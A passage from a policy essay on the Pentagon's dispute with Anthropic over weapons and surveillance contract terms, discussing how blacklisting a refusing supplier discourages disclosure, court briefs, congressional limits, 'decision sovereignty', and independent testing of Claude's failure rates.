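Whoever was right about the contract, punishing a supplier for such a refusal can also make other suppliers less willing to admit that their models are unfit. Suppose half the models that companies offer for a military task are unfit, and companies with unfit models admit this 80% of the time. If a company says nothing, there is about a 17% chance that its model is unfit. If the threat of a blacklist makes companies admit it only 10% of the time, that chance rises to about 47%, and the Pentagon would learn very little from its other vendors' silence.

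There are some signs of this effect. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies said that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026) reports that in November a think tank aligned with Trump urged the appeals court not to rehear the case and pointed to Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI. Using a company's warnings against it in court gives it a reason to publish fewer of them.

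The appeals court said the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions. That reasoning protects a company that criticises the government and then signs, but not one that gives a technical warning by refusing to sign, as Anthropic did over weapons.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, former secretaries of the armed services also filed a brief in support of Anthropic, as did former senior national security officials and Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary. Their support makes it harder to dismiss the company's position as uninformed about war, but it isn't evidence of how often Claude would choose the wrong target.

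### Limits set by Congress or by the buyer

Castro argues that neither a cabinet secretary nor a chief executive should settle these limits in a private negotiation. He wants Congress to define the boundaries of military AI in law, and the Pentagon to publish detailed rules on human control and auditing. He thinks the Pentagon should keep ultimate authority over lawful use, but that technical safeguards in a model could add protection, as they do in aerospace. Castro works for a think tank whose supporters include corporations, but he criticises both sides.

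Legislation suits the surveillance question better than the weapons question. Congress could forbid the government to use AI to compile files on Americans without a warrant, and the ban would apply to every supplier and remain sensible as models improved. A law that declared language models too unreliable for weapons could be out of date within a year. For weapons, Congress could specify who must test a model, under what conditions, and which official must accept the remaining risk. It could also require that official to read the supplier's warnings and answer them in writing.

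This would take time, and the Pentagon has a contract to sign in the meantime. A company could still refuse to sell for a use Congress had approved, unless the government compelled it. But its refusal would matter less, because the public would no longer rely on a supplier's terms of service for protection.

A proposal known as decision sovereignty starts from the buyer's perspective and would bar suppliers from setting any operational limits. This would make responsibility clear, because nobody could blame a software company's policy if a commander used a model badly. It would also prevent a foreign or hostile supplier from quietly shaping what an army can do.

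Limits would be easy to remove from the contract but much harder to remove from the model, because the model's refusals come from training. The Pentagon would have to require suppliers to disclose the refusals they know about, and it would have to test for others and perhaps pay for versions trained differently. If the supplier's limit had been right, removing it would also remove a protection. To make up for that, the supplier's reasons would have to reach someone who can say no and isn't responsible for deploying the system quickly.

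The weapons dispute could then become largely a matter of testing. Anthropic could list the situations in which it expects Claude to fail, and the Pentagon could add the conditions it expects in battle. Testers independent of both Anthropic and the office buying the weapon could test Claude under both sets of conditions and share the failure rates with everyone cleared to see them. If Claude did well, Anthropic would have to say whether its objection had been about reliability. If it did badly, an official who still wanted to use it would have to accept responsibility in writing for the expected number of mistakes.
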